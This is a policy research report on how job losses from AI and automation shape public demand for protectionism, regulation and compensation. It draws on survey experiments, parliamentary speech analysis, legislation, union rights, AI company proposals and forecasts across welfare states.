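*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) reports a mid-2018 survey of 6,355 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of seven versions of a news article about a clothing factory. In the comparison version, the factory was changing but nobody lost a job. In the other six, it was about to close because of labour-saving technology, falling demand, bad management, or a move of production to a rich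 country, a poor country, or a poor country with abusive working conditions. Respondents then said whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially, or restrict imports.

People who read the comparison story preferred benefits and training to import barriers by a large margin. News of layoffs raised support for financial help by a tenth or less, but raised support for import barriers by 20 to 200 percent, depending on the cause of the layoffs. Moving production abroad had two to three times the effect of new technology or weak demand. Changing the destination from France to Cambodia alone added 6 percentage points, more than half the comparison group's support for import barriers. That support must have been below 12 percent, so import barriers remained a minority choice even when it tripled.

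Bad management was the exception, making people want more help for the workers but hardly any more trade protection, perhaps because import barriers would also have rewarded the managers.

The story about layoffs caused by technology raised demand for import barriers, although tariffs do little to bring back work that machines now do. This looks like misdirected blame, but people may have been reacting to the job losses rather than the machines, because the comparison story had no layoffs.

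Trump supporters were almost twice as protectionist as Clinton supporters overall, but Clinton supporters who had read about production moving abroad wanted as much protection as Trump supporters who hadn't. Di Tella and Rodrik take this as a sign that a campaign could easily shift opinion by choosing which story to tell.

### American robots and foreign robots

In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) suggest why voters might object less to automation than to imports. They argue that economic nationalists want their country to export more and import less. The United States sells advanced technology, so limiting automation would hurt a successful American industry, and a nationalist would rather compensate the affected workers. This objection to limiting automation does not apply if the machines come from abroad.

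Chaudoin and Mangini ran an experiment on 3,154 Americans in September and October 2020. Everyone read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In different versions, the company replaced workers with American technology, replaced them with technology from Europe and Asia, moved the jobs to another state or moved them overseas. People then rated unemployment benefits, tariffs and limits on automation from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated each policy's share of the total. For example, ratings of 60, 50 and 40 would give shares of 40, 33 and 27 percent.

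| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Tariffs on cars | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American robots | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign robots | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

A story that blamed layoffs on foreign robots shifted about two points from benefits to limits on automation and did not change responses on tariffs. This is a small effect, roughly four or five points on the original 100-point scale. Only 63 percent of respondents could correctly name the cause of the layoffs afterwards, so the effect might be larger among those who took in the story.

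For AI, this difference matters most outside the United States. The best-known models are American, so a German payroll clerk who loses her job to one is in the same position as the Americans who read about foreign robots. Chaudoin and Mangini's theory implies that she would want limits on the technology more than an American clerk would. Limits that applied only to foreign models would be both trade protection and a restriction on technology to protect jobs. The evidence for this is thin, because all the respondents were American and the only trade barrier they could rate was a tariff on cars, which would not affect foreign software.

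### Two kinds of misdirected blame

People may act against foreigners over job losses caused by automation for two reasons. Some are mistaken about the cause, which is easy when technological change is hard to see. Others know the cause but like technology or think nobody can stop it, so they ask the government to restrict foreign competition, which it can control. Correcting the facts should change the minds of the first group but not the second.

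In American election surveys, workers at higher risk of automation are more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration, even after accounting for the usual explanations of those views.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues for the second reason. A decade of national surveys shows that Americans view technology favourably even though they worry about the jobs it takes, so she expects them to favour policies against outsiders to protect domestic workers. In her experiment, she told some Americans about job losses at a manufacturer and gave others a story without layoffs. According to Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, the automation story had no average effect on support for restricting trade or immigration. Reactions differed by party, however, so some voters may still respond as Wu expects. The story did make people more willing to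 restrict companies' use of new technology.

Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, tried to correct people's beliefs about what threatens jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies with the same result: people who opposed immigration and trade still opposed them after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs than either. According to Ladreit, the information changed people's beliefs about the threat but not their policy preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade.

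Zhang's result implies that governments probably won't calm anti-immigrant feeling by explaining that AI took the jobs. But it gives no sign that news about automation makes people blame foreigners more.

Ladreit's own experiment most clearly isolates the effect of the cause given for layoffs. In August and September 2022 she surveyed 2,977 people chosen to match the American population. All read that a food manufacturer was laying off a fifth of its workers. The comparison group got no explanation, while the others read that machines would take over part of production. Some of them had first learned that the World Bank ranks the American government among the most effective in the world.

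Naming robots did not change average support for any of the policies in the experiment, which included retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs and immigration limits. Retraining and financial help were already popular, with nearly three-quarters of the comparison group in favour.

She found two likely reasons. Once people knew the firm was automating, they were more inclined to think it was justified. They also worried more about American jobs in general, but no more about their own.

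The more worrying exception is respondents who reported that robots or foreign competition had already cost them a job. When the article gave no reason for the layoffs, this group supported tariffs and immigration limits more than other respondents did, but the difference disappeared when the article named robots as the cause. These workers seem to have blamed foreigners when no cause was given. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one part of a modest sample, but a wave of AI layoffs would make this group much larger.

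### How easily AI job loss could become protectionism

On this evidence, job loss to AI would not lead to protectionism by itself. It could do so fairly easily if people lost work to AI and to foreigners at the same time, or if a party persuaded them that they had. For example, an employer might automate half its payroll department and move the other half to a cheaper country. A politician could then blame foreigners without saying anything false, and this is the kind of story that moved Di Tella and Rodrik's respondents most.

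Politicians also have a reason to blame foreign competition for job loss. Battiston and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Sophie Borwein and co-authors found that promising to protect workers from automation and AI helped a candidate less than promising to protect them from offshoring. A party that wants to benefit from job loss may therefore do better by campaigning against foreign competition, even in places where software caused most of the losses. Rodrik described a similar route, in which parties change the subject, as almost unstudied.

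What people blame for job losses probably also affects whether they want more welfare or less. idw's *Warum es politisch relevant ist, ob Menschen eher Angst vor KI* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, describes a study of 1,112 Austrians surveyed in 2021 and 2022. Those who saw technological change as the main risk to jobs tended to favour social policy over regulation. People who saw immigration as the main risk wanted to protect the domestic labour market, supported more deregulation within the country and were less supportive of social benefits. Among those worried about offshoring, policy preferences depended on whether they were on the left or the right.

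The researchers, led by Licia Bobzien of the University of Potsdam, think that technology makes people see a conflict between workers and employers, while immigration makes them see one between natives and newcomers. Their study is not an experiment, and people who already dislike immigration may name it as the main risk for that reason. If their explanation is right, though, a radical right party that redirected anger about AI towards migrants would also weaken demand for compensation.

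AI may provoke a more direct reaction than robots have. The experiments above concern factories, and most respondents could think the story was about somebody else. In a 2025 experiment that Battiston and colleagues describe, Massimo Anelli and co-authors showed people videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People whose own work is threatened seem to focus on the technology itself, which would favour restricting it over protectionism.

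### Job losses, profits and the demand for strict rules

Whom people blame for job loss depends on its stated cause, and how strictly they want workplace AI regulated depends on what else happens at the firm. In spring 2024, Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries, describing different outcomes of using AI at work and asking how strict the rules should be. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing the firm extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

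People may object more to job losses that seem pointless than to those that make a company richer. Similarly, Ladreit's respondents judged layoffs more justified if machines were taking over the work. People may also expect to share in higher profits through wages, taxes or lower prices. If so, their tolerance of profitable layoffs would depend on getting that share.

The current pattern of displacement only partly fits the scenario that people accept most readily. Young workers can see that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but any new jobs AI creates may appear in other occupations or cities, or years later. Forecasters should therefore expect less demand for strict rules in places where people losing their jobs can see new ones being created.

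Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the scenario changed answers across the political spectrum. Radical right voters were as sensitive to the effect on jobs as anyone else. Sacchi and Buzzelli think left-wing parties could appeal to some of these voters by proposing rules about jobs. A radical right party could equally propose such rules.

### Choosing between packages of rules

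A law combines several features, and a poll that asks about each one separately can't show which matters most. A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between two complete proposals with randomly assigned features. A person may choose a proposal despite disliking some of its features, but over thousands of choices, researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

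Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

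People chose proposals with the safety aim 56 percent of the time and those with the innovation aim 44 percent of the time, a gap of 12 points. The gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The safety gap understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. If p is how often people chose safety when the two aims differed, then

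0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p, so p is about 0.6

Six in ten is a clear majority but not an overwhelming one. People chose the proposal shown first 56 percent of the time, so position on the screen mattered almost as much as the proposal's aim. The computer balanced the positions, so this doesn't bias the result, but it suggests that many respondents had no firm opinion. About 39 percent failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

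The preference for safety was as strong for the workplace as for policing and warfare, but the other two preferences were weaker. People had no clear view on whether governments or technology firms should write the workplace rules, and only modestly preferred international rules.

These results don't show that the public would choose safety regulation over job protection, because Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents no separate option for protecting jobs. Job loss is one of the main worries about AI at work, so respondents could easily have taken "safety against AI harms" to mean safety from dismissal. They also read a balanced summary of benefits and risks before judging the workplace proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg found that occupation made no difference to general support for regulating AI, while people who saw AI as risky were more supportive.

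Well-paid, highly educated managers and professionals had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did. Their jobs are among the most exposed to generative AI, and they have more influence than most people over what governments do.

### Small differences between welfare regimes

Three of the seven countries belong to the main welfare types, and their answers look alike.

| | Welfare regime | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Where they should apply |
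|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Liberal | 5.54 | Strong preference | Government | Internationally |
| United States | Liberal | 5.40 | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Conservative | 5.30 | Strong preference | Government | Internationally |
| China | Outside the main types | 5.59 | Not clearly distinguishable from zero | Government | Nationally |
| Brazil | Outside the main types | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | Internationally |
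| South Africa | Outside the main types | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | Internationally |
| India | Outside the main types | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | Internationally |

Britain and Germany differ by 0.24 points in support for regulation, about a sixth of the typical spread of answers within a country. The gap between Britain and the United States, which have the same type of welfare regime, is more than half as large. On international rules, Britain agrees with Germany rather than the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the weaker support for international rules in China and the United States to the two countries' lead in AI, which is unrelated to their welfare states.

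No Nordic country took part, though four were in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey. In that survey, support for an AI regulator was highest in Britain, a liberal welfare state, and lowest in Italy and South Korea, which fit none of the three main welfare state types.

Most other experiments can't compare welfare regimes. For example, in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested how people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States judge a firm's decision to automate, and chose those countries partly because they are so similar.

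In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

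These effects did not differ significantly among the three countries. But only about 900 people in each country read each statement, so the difference between two countries' effects has a margin of error of about 6 points. A statement could have worked almost twice as well in Italy as in Germany without the study clearly detecting it. The evidence does rule out very large differences between welfare regimes.

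### From a survey answer to a signature

The pessimistic politician's statement raised support for particular policies less than it raised the general wish for somebody to act. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. The statements had more effect on support for taxing robots, which was clearly higher among people who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one.

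Battiston and colleagues also measured action by putting three real petitions on Change.org, one for each point of view. Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Surveys that only ask whether people support stricter rules could overstate the number who would act on that support by a similar margin.

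The evidence only partly supports the claim that politicising AI demobilises people. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a party opposed to AI would say, had no clear effect.

None of these effects remained when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. In between, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have weakened the influence of the few paragraphs by an invented politician that participants had read. Real parties repeat their messages for years, so an experiment with a single reading probably understates what a campaign could do.

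In a real campaign, however, voters would also hear the other side. Battiston and colleagues' respondents each read a statement from at most one politician, and even the balanced statement came from a single speaker. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) report an experiment with Americans and Germans in which telling people what researchers expect automation to do to the labour market made them less worried. That reassurance might fail if the forecasts turned out wrong and people saw colleagues lose their jobs.

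Exposed workers may react differently from the public as a whole. The statements moved people towards the balanced petition overall, but they moved people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and those not in work, education or training, towards the extremes.

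## What parties, lawmakers, unions and companies have proposed

Workers who expect AI to take their job mostly want money and limits on automation. Politicians mostly propose investing in AI, and members of national parliaments hardly mention compensation. The radical right, which won votes from workers exposed to robots and imports, has so far sided with the pro-business parties. Opposition to AI has become a campaign issue in the United States, but candidates and voters there have focused much more on data centres than on jobs.

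### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words related to AI and automation produced 19,411 candidates, and a language model then picked out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work.

Speeches about AI that touched on work rose from about 0.2 percent of parliamentary speeches in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026. Over the same period, all speeches about AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of the total, and the share of them that touched on work rose from 18 to 34 percent.

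The language model also recorded what each speaker wanted done. The last column shows the biggest topics within each response.

| Response | Share of all responses | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and adoption | 55.2% | National growth (39%), help for firms and public services to adopt AI (31%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work (36%), safeguards against job loss (27%) |
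| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%), research talent (29%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64%), shorter working hours (36%) |

The broad categories overstate parliaments' concern for displaced workers. More than a third of the proposed regulation concerns copyright and the media, and less than half of the proposed training is for people already in work. Safeguards against job loss make up about 6 percent of all responses (27 percent of 21.8 percent), and retraining employees about 9 percent. With compensation included, around 18 percent of responses address workers who might lose their jobs. These figures are approximate because the topics come from a rougher, exploratory analysis.

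Compensation came up only 125 times, fewer than four times per parliament in more than three years. This count probably understates how much help parties would give, because it leaves out proposals that don't mention AI, such as higher unemployment benefits, even when they would also help workers replaced by software. It does show that parties have so far rarely presented AI as a reason to expand the welfare state.

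### The radical left wants limits and the radical right doesn't

Party families (groups of similar parties in different countries) discuss AI and work about equally often but disagree about what AI means for work. A speech could describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity, so the shares in each row can add up to more than 100 percent.

| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
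|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and investment |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Investment and adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | About a third | 80 to 86% | Investment and adoption |
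| Radical right | Slightly more than the mainstream right | 80 to 86% | Investment and adoption |

Social democrats are in the middle because they usually call for regulation in speeches that describe AI as a threat, but nearly always call for investment when they describe it as an opportunity.

The radical right's position on AI is surprising, given its gains in regions that lost factory jobs. Chueri and Törnberg argue that parties fit new issues into language they already use. Radical right politicians talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, which makes it easy for them to support AI. Rules that give unions more say at work fit their usual message less well.

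Radical right parties may also be enthusiastic about AI because this carries little political risk for them. Many of their voters do manual work, which generative AI has barely affected so far. The parties would have more reason to change their position if office workers became a larger share of their voters, or if AI combined with robots began to replace drivers and warehouse staff.

### Country differences don't follow welfare regimes

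Speakers in the parliaments of Spain, Italy, Belgium and Chile were among the most likely to describe AI as a threat to work, while those in the United States, Canada, Germany and Taiwan leaned strongly towards opportunity. The evidence for a link with the welfare state is mixed. The United States and Canada, both liberal regimes, are on the same side, as are Spain and Italy in southern Europe. But Belgium and Germany are on opposite sides, although both have conservative regimes with strong insurance for regular workers. The theory of insiders would also predict loud demands to protect jobs in Germany. Chueri and Törnberg do not single out any of the four Nordic parliaments in the sample.

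The country figures are rough. A country needed only 25 speeches with a clear diagnosis to be included, and a share based on 25 speeches has a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points. The country figures also don't adjust for which parties gave the speeches. The party family results are better evidence because they adjust for country.

Governing parties also spoke more about opportunity and investment, and less about threats and regulation, than opposition parties of the same family in the same country and year. This may be because ministers answer for growth and run public services that could use AI. The comparison can't prove that being in office causes the difference, but if it does, parties that attack AI in opposition may soften once they govern. The difference between party families is larger than the difference between government and opposition.

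### How reliable is the coding?

The language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each speech in its original language without being told the speaker's party. It agreed with a human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 98 percent of 538 speeches. In labeling the responses, it scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly added labels lower the score. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and the score for those was 0.83.

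Errors of that size wouldn't change the main result. If the model had missed as many mentions of compensation as it found, the share would rise from 2.3 to about 4.5 percent.

A bigger problem is that the sample covers only debates in the full lower house, which excludes committees, upper houses, and state and regional parliaments. In the United States, that leaves out the Senate, where Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right have been two of the loudest critics of AI job loss, and the state legislatures, which have passed most American laws on AI.

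### Bills in Congress and the states

Sanders has made proposals in several of the five directions. In October 2025 his committee staff warned in a report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They got that figure by asking ChatGPT to rate occupations, so it isn't a serious forecast. In 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards.

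In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as systems that can either plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or at least match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but it had little chance in the Republican Congress of the time.

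The ban counts as safety regulation because it would make sense even if AI put nobody out of work. It would still protect many jobs under its second definition, which covers systems that match people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Such systems could replace payroll clerks, managers and accountants.

His third proposal is compensation through a public wealth fund, built with a one-time tax of 50 percent on AI companies' stock (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Donald Trump, who opposes most limits on AI, was also preparing in June to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders. The two sides may therefore agree more easily on public ownership than on regulation.

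State laws deal with work more directly, but most are narrow. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to say whether AI or automation was a cause. That could eventually show voters how many layoffs involve AI, though firms have reasons not to disclose it. Oregon barred the use of the title "nurse" for AI systems. California's legislature voted to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Two months later, Trump signed an order that sought to limit state curbs on AI (Fortune, 2025).

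Few of these measures would protect a clerk's job. The New York rule only collects information, and the California bill would have required human involvement in dismissals but would not have prevented them. American lawmakers have been more willing to bar AI from doing the work of licensed professions, as Illinois did for therapists, probably because they can defend such laws as protection for patients.

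### Jobs and data centres in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning on technology far more than before. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertising on holding the industry to account, and put the spending at about $60 million. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common message tied data centres and large technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. The other themes it highlights include children's safety, health insurers' use of AI to deny claims, and the dangers of AI itself, but not job loss.

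Some candidates campaigned against data centres. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, notes that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers".

In the national exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving at most three in ten for all other issues, including data centres. These results are compatible because voters can have several major factors but only one top issue. Most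 Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but most of those who did still voted Republican.

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures examined by Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures against data centres, of which 17 were full or partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums, while the rest included zoning rules and requirements for a local vote. They also rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a stricter review process. All six local votes held earlier in the year had also gone against data centres.

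None of these measures concerned employment. An essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that fear of AI taking jobs still contributed to the anger, because data centres gave people a way to express a wider worry about the technology. That is plausible, since people can't vote on the software their employers use. But electricity bills, noise and water use could explain the result on their own, and many of the votes took place in small towns in Ohio, Illinois and Maine, not in the large cities where most office workers exposed to AI live. A poll asking opponents of data centres whether they also feared for their jobs would help settle this.

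PBS News reported that opposition to data centers rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 percent in the summer. By then, New York had become the first state to adopt a moratorium, according to *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

The election also gave politicians less reason to avoid the subject for fear of industry spending. Crypto and AI groups spent $250 million on the campaign, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and most of the money they put into competitive races backed losing candidates. Much of that money came from crypto, including the $64 million spent against Brown in Ohio. Hashim (2026) notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political fund, lost the only competitive race it entered. He adds that strong federal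 legislation became much more likely, though the bills he has in mind mostly concern frontier AI safety.

### What unions can demand

Unions can win limits on AI without a new law, but how much they can win depends on national labour law and on which workers they represent.

In the United States, the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, wants employers to disclose how they use AI and to guarantee that it won't lead to layoffs or pay cuts. It also wants to ban automated decisions on hiring and dismissal. The largest nurses' union wants a veto over any technology that affects patients. The federation's member unions have won less than it is asking for. Garekar reports that the Communications Workers of America secured rules on automated surveillance. In May 2026, after a union of journalists won an arbitration case, the owner of Politico had to shut down two AI tools that had produced error-filled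 reports without an editor's review.

Dockworkers have won the strongest limits on automation in the United States. Those on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their 2025 contract keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. They had the leverage to win this because a strike closes the ports within hours. Office workers have less leverage because an insurer, for example, can manage without a few payroll clerks for much longer, and only about 1% of US finance workers belong to a union.

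| | What the law gives workers when an employer brings in AI | What it doesn't give them |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The employer must negotiate with the union before any major change | A veto, since the employer decides if talks fail |
| Germany | The works council, a body elected by staff, must agree to software that can monitor employees, and can hire an expert on AI at the firm's expense | A right to stop dismissals, although it can often force the firm to pay severance |
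| South Korea | Since March 2026, unions can legally strike over business decisions that affect working conditions | A say for the large majority of workers who have no union |
| United States | Whatever the union's contract says | Any general right to be consulted |

German works councils have bargained over AI mainly as a question of surveillance and data, because the law gives them a veto there. But in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a works council had no say when employees used ChatGPT through their private accounts. Severance plans are meant for larger changes, so a firm that replaces one clerk at a time may never have to negotiate one.

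South Korean unions are more confrontational. In January 2026, after Hyundai announced plans to put humanoid robots in its factories, its union said that not one would enter a plant without an agreement. The new strike law gives such threats more weight. But the Hyundai union represents well-paid permanent employees, like the insiders in Rueda's theory. A victory for it would not help subcontractors or young people looking for a first job.

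These differences partly match the prediction that organised insiders in conservative welfare states will defend their jobs most effectively. Swedish unions, which represent a far larger share of workers than German unions do, use their strength mainly to negotiate how people move to new work. But unions in all four countries have little to offer graduates whom firms don't hire.

### What AI companies propose

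AI companies have said more about compensation than most parties have. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of about 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, published that October, grouped outside economists' ideas by how severe the disruption might be. Training grants and faster permits for AI infrastructure would suit almost any scenario. If many workers lost their jobs, the government could add taxes on computing and a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by AI. In the most extreme scenario, it could set up a national wealth fund that holds stakes in AI companies. Anthropic presented these as options to study and did not endorse all of them.

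OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. It also suggested shifting taxes from wages towards capital, testing a four-day week at full pay, and expanding benefits automatically when displacement passes a set level. Automatic expansion would avoid the delays built into earlier American and French aid for displaced workers.

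The sums matter more than the labels. Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion a year from American customers, an invented but convenient figure. A 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion. Raising a dismissed clerk's benefits from Florida's quarter of her take-home pay to Germany's 60 percent would cost about $17,500 a year if she used to take home $50,000:

$6 billion ÷ $17,500 ≈ 340,000 clerks

That would pay for a modest wave of layoffs but not a large one. The wealth fund Sanders wants would have $60 billion a year to spend if its shares were worth $1.5 trillion and returned 4 percent annually. That is only about $175 for each American, but it would cover 3.4 million dismissed workers if it went to them alone.

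The companies' proposals include compensation but avoid restrictions that would protect jobs. They would leave the companies free to sell AI to any employer, and several would speed up the building of data centres. Companies have an interest in that outcome, and their political spending doesn't always match their policy papers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. No company has volunteered to pay such a tax before a law requires it.

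### The gap between fear and supply

Chueri's earlier survey of workers in 27 countries shares some categories with the analysis of the speeches, so the two can be roughly compared. Because their percentages measure different things, only the order within each column is informative.

| Policy | Support among workers who expect AI to take their job | Place in parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|
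| Robot tax | About 60% | Part of regulation and restriction, where safeguards against job loss are about 6% of all responses |
| Basic income | About 55% | Part of compensation, 2.3% |
| Adult training | About 53% | 20.6%, less than half of it for employees |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Part of compensation, 2.3% |
| Investment in AI | Not asked | 55.2% |

Chueri and Törnberg warn that they can't prove a failure of representation, because the survey and the speeches cover different people, countries and years. Workers might also approve of investment in AI if asked. Still, the policy most popular with threatened workers has hardly any advocates outside the radical left. Training, which these workers like less than other workers do, comes up about nine times as often in speeches as compensation.

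Many American voters seem to think neither party represents them on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 67 percent disapproved of how Trump handles AI. But only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it, and about three in ten in each party said neither was better.

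The radical left already holds the position but is small in most countries and rarely governs. Social democrats could adopt it more easily than the parties to their right, because they have ties to unions and about half of their statements about AI and work already describe a threat. But this is still difficult for them because they often govern and also want the votes of professionals who expect AI to help their careers.

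A radical right party would have to change its economic position, but this has happened before. The French National Front favoured low taxes and a small state in the 1980s, and under Marine Le Pen it became a defender of pensions and early retirement. A robot tax would suit such a party better than basic income would, because it appealed more to the people in Chueri's survey who thought many benefit recipients were undeserving. In the United States, Hawley has already moved in this direction. In November 2025 he and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring companies to report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI.

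European radical right parties also have the easier option of blaming American AI companies for lost jobs and calling for national champions to replace them, since they already talk about technological sovereignty. That would turn anger about displacement into support for both protectionism and faster AI development, and workers could still lose their jobs to AI made by domestic companies.

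## Forecasts for each type of welfare state

If AI eliminated 3 percent of jobs in two years, radical and populist parties or candidates would probably gain between 0.5 and 1 percentage point of the vote in the United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy and South Korea. The differences between these countries' forecasts are smaller than the uncertainty about how threatened office workers vote. The type of welfare state seems to be a better guide to how governments would respond than to how much these parties would gain. Nearly all published forecasts concern the United States, and most of them cover job losses rather than political effects.

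### What forecasters expect for jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. Economists gave 39 percent to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, 47 percent to the moderate one, in which it can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and 14 percent to the rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

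Economists and superforecasters also forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The median economist expected 61 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, roughly what an ageing population would produce anyway. With rapid AI progress, the median forecasts were about 59 and 55 percent, and the researchers attribute around half of the fall by 2050, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer. Economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with an 80 percent range for 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

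Economists expected unemployment to be 5 percent in 2030, and only 6 percent under rapid progress. Together with the participation figures, this implies that about 5 percent fewer people would have jobs in 2030 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but most of the difference would be people who had stopped looking for work. They don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could miss most of the displacement.

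On 5 December 2026, forecasters in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, expected US employment to be the same in 2027 as in 2025, and 0.9 percent lower in 2030. If AI stops improving, they expected employment to rise by 0.9 percent by 2030.

Drawing a straight line between the quartiles of the economists' published forecasts gives roughly a 40 percent chance that employment in 2030 will be at least 3 percent below its 2025 level, and about 28 percent if AI stagnates. The 12-point difference is close to the 14 percent chance that the economists gave to rapid AI progress. A 3 percent loss within two years, caused mainly by AI, is less likely, with perhaps a one in ten chance before 2030. That may be too low, because AI has advanced quickly since the economists answered.

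### Hall's two-point threshold

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has made the most specific political forecast. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, he predicted in May 2026 that real backlash in the United States will begin once unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He admits that the two-point threshold is speculative. He based it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment cost the president's party about one point of the vote in past presidential elections. A two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024.

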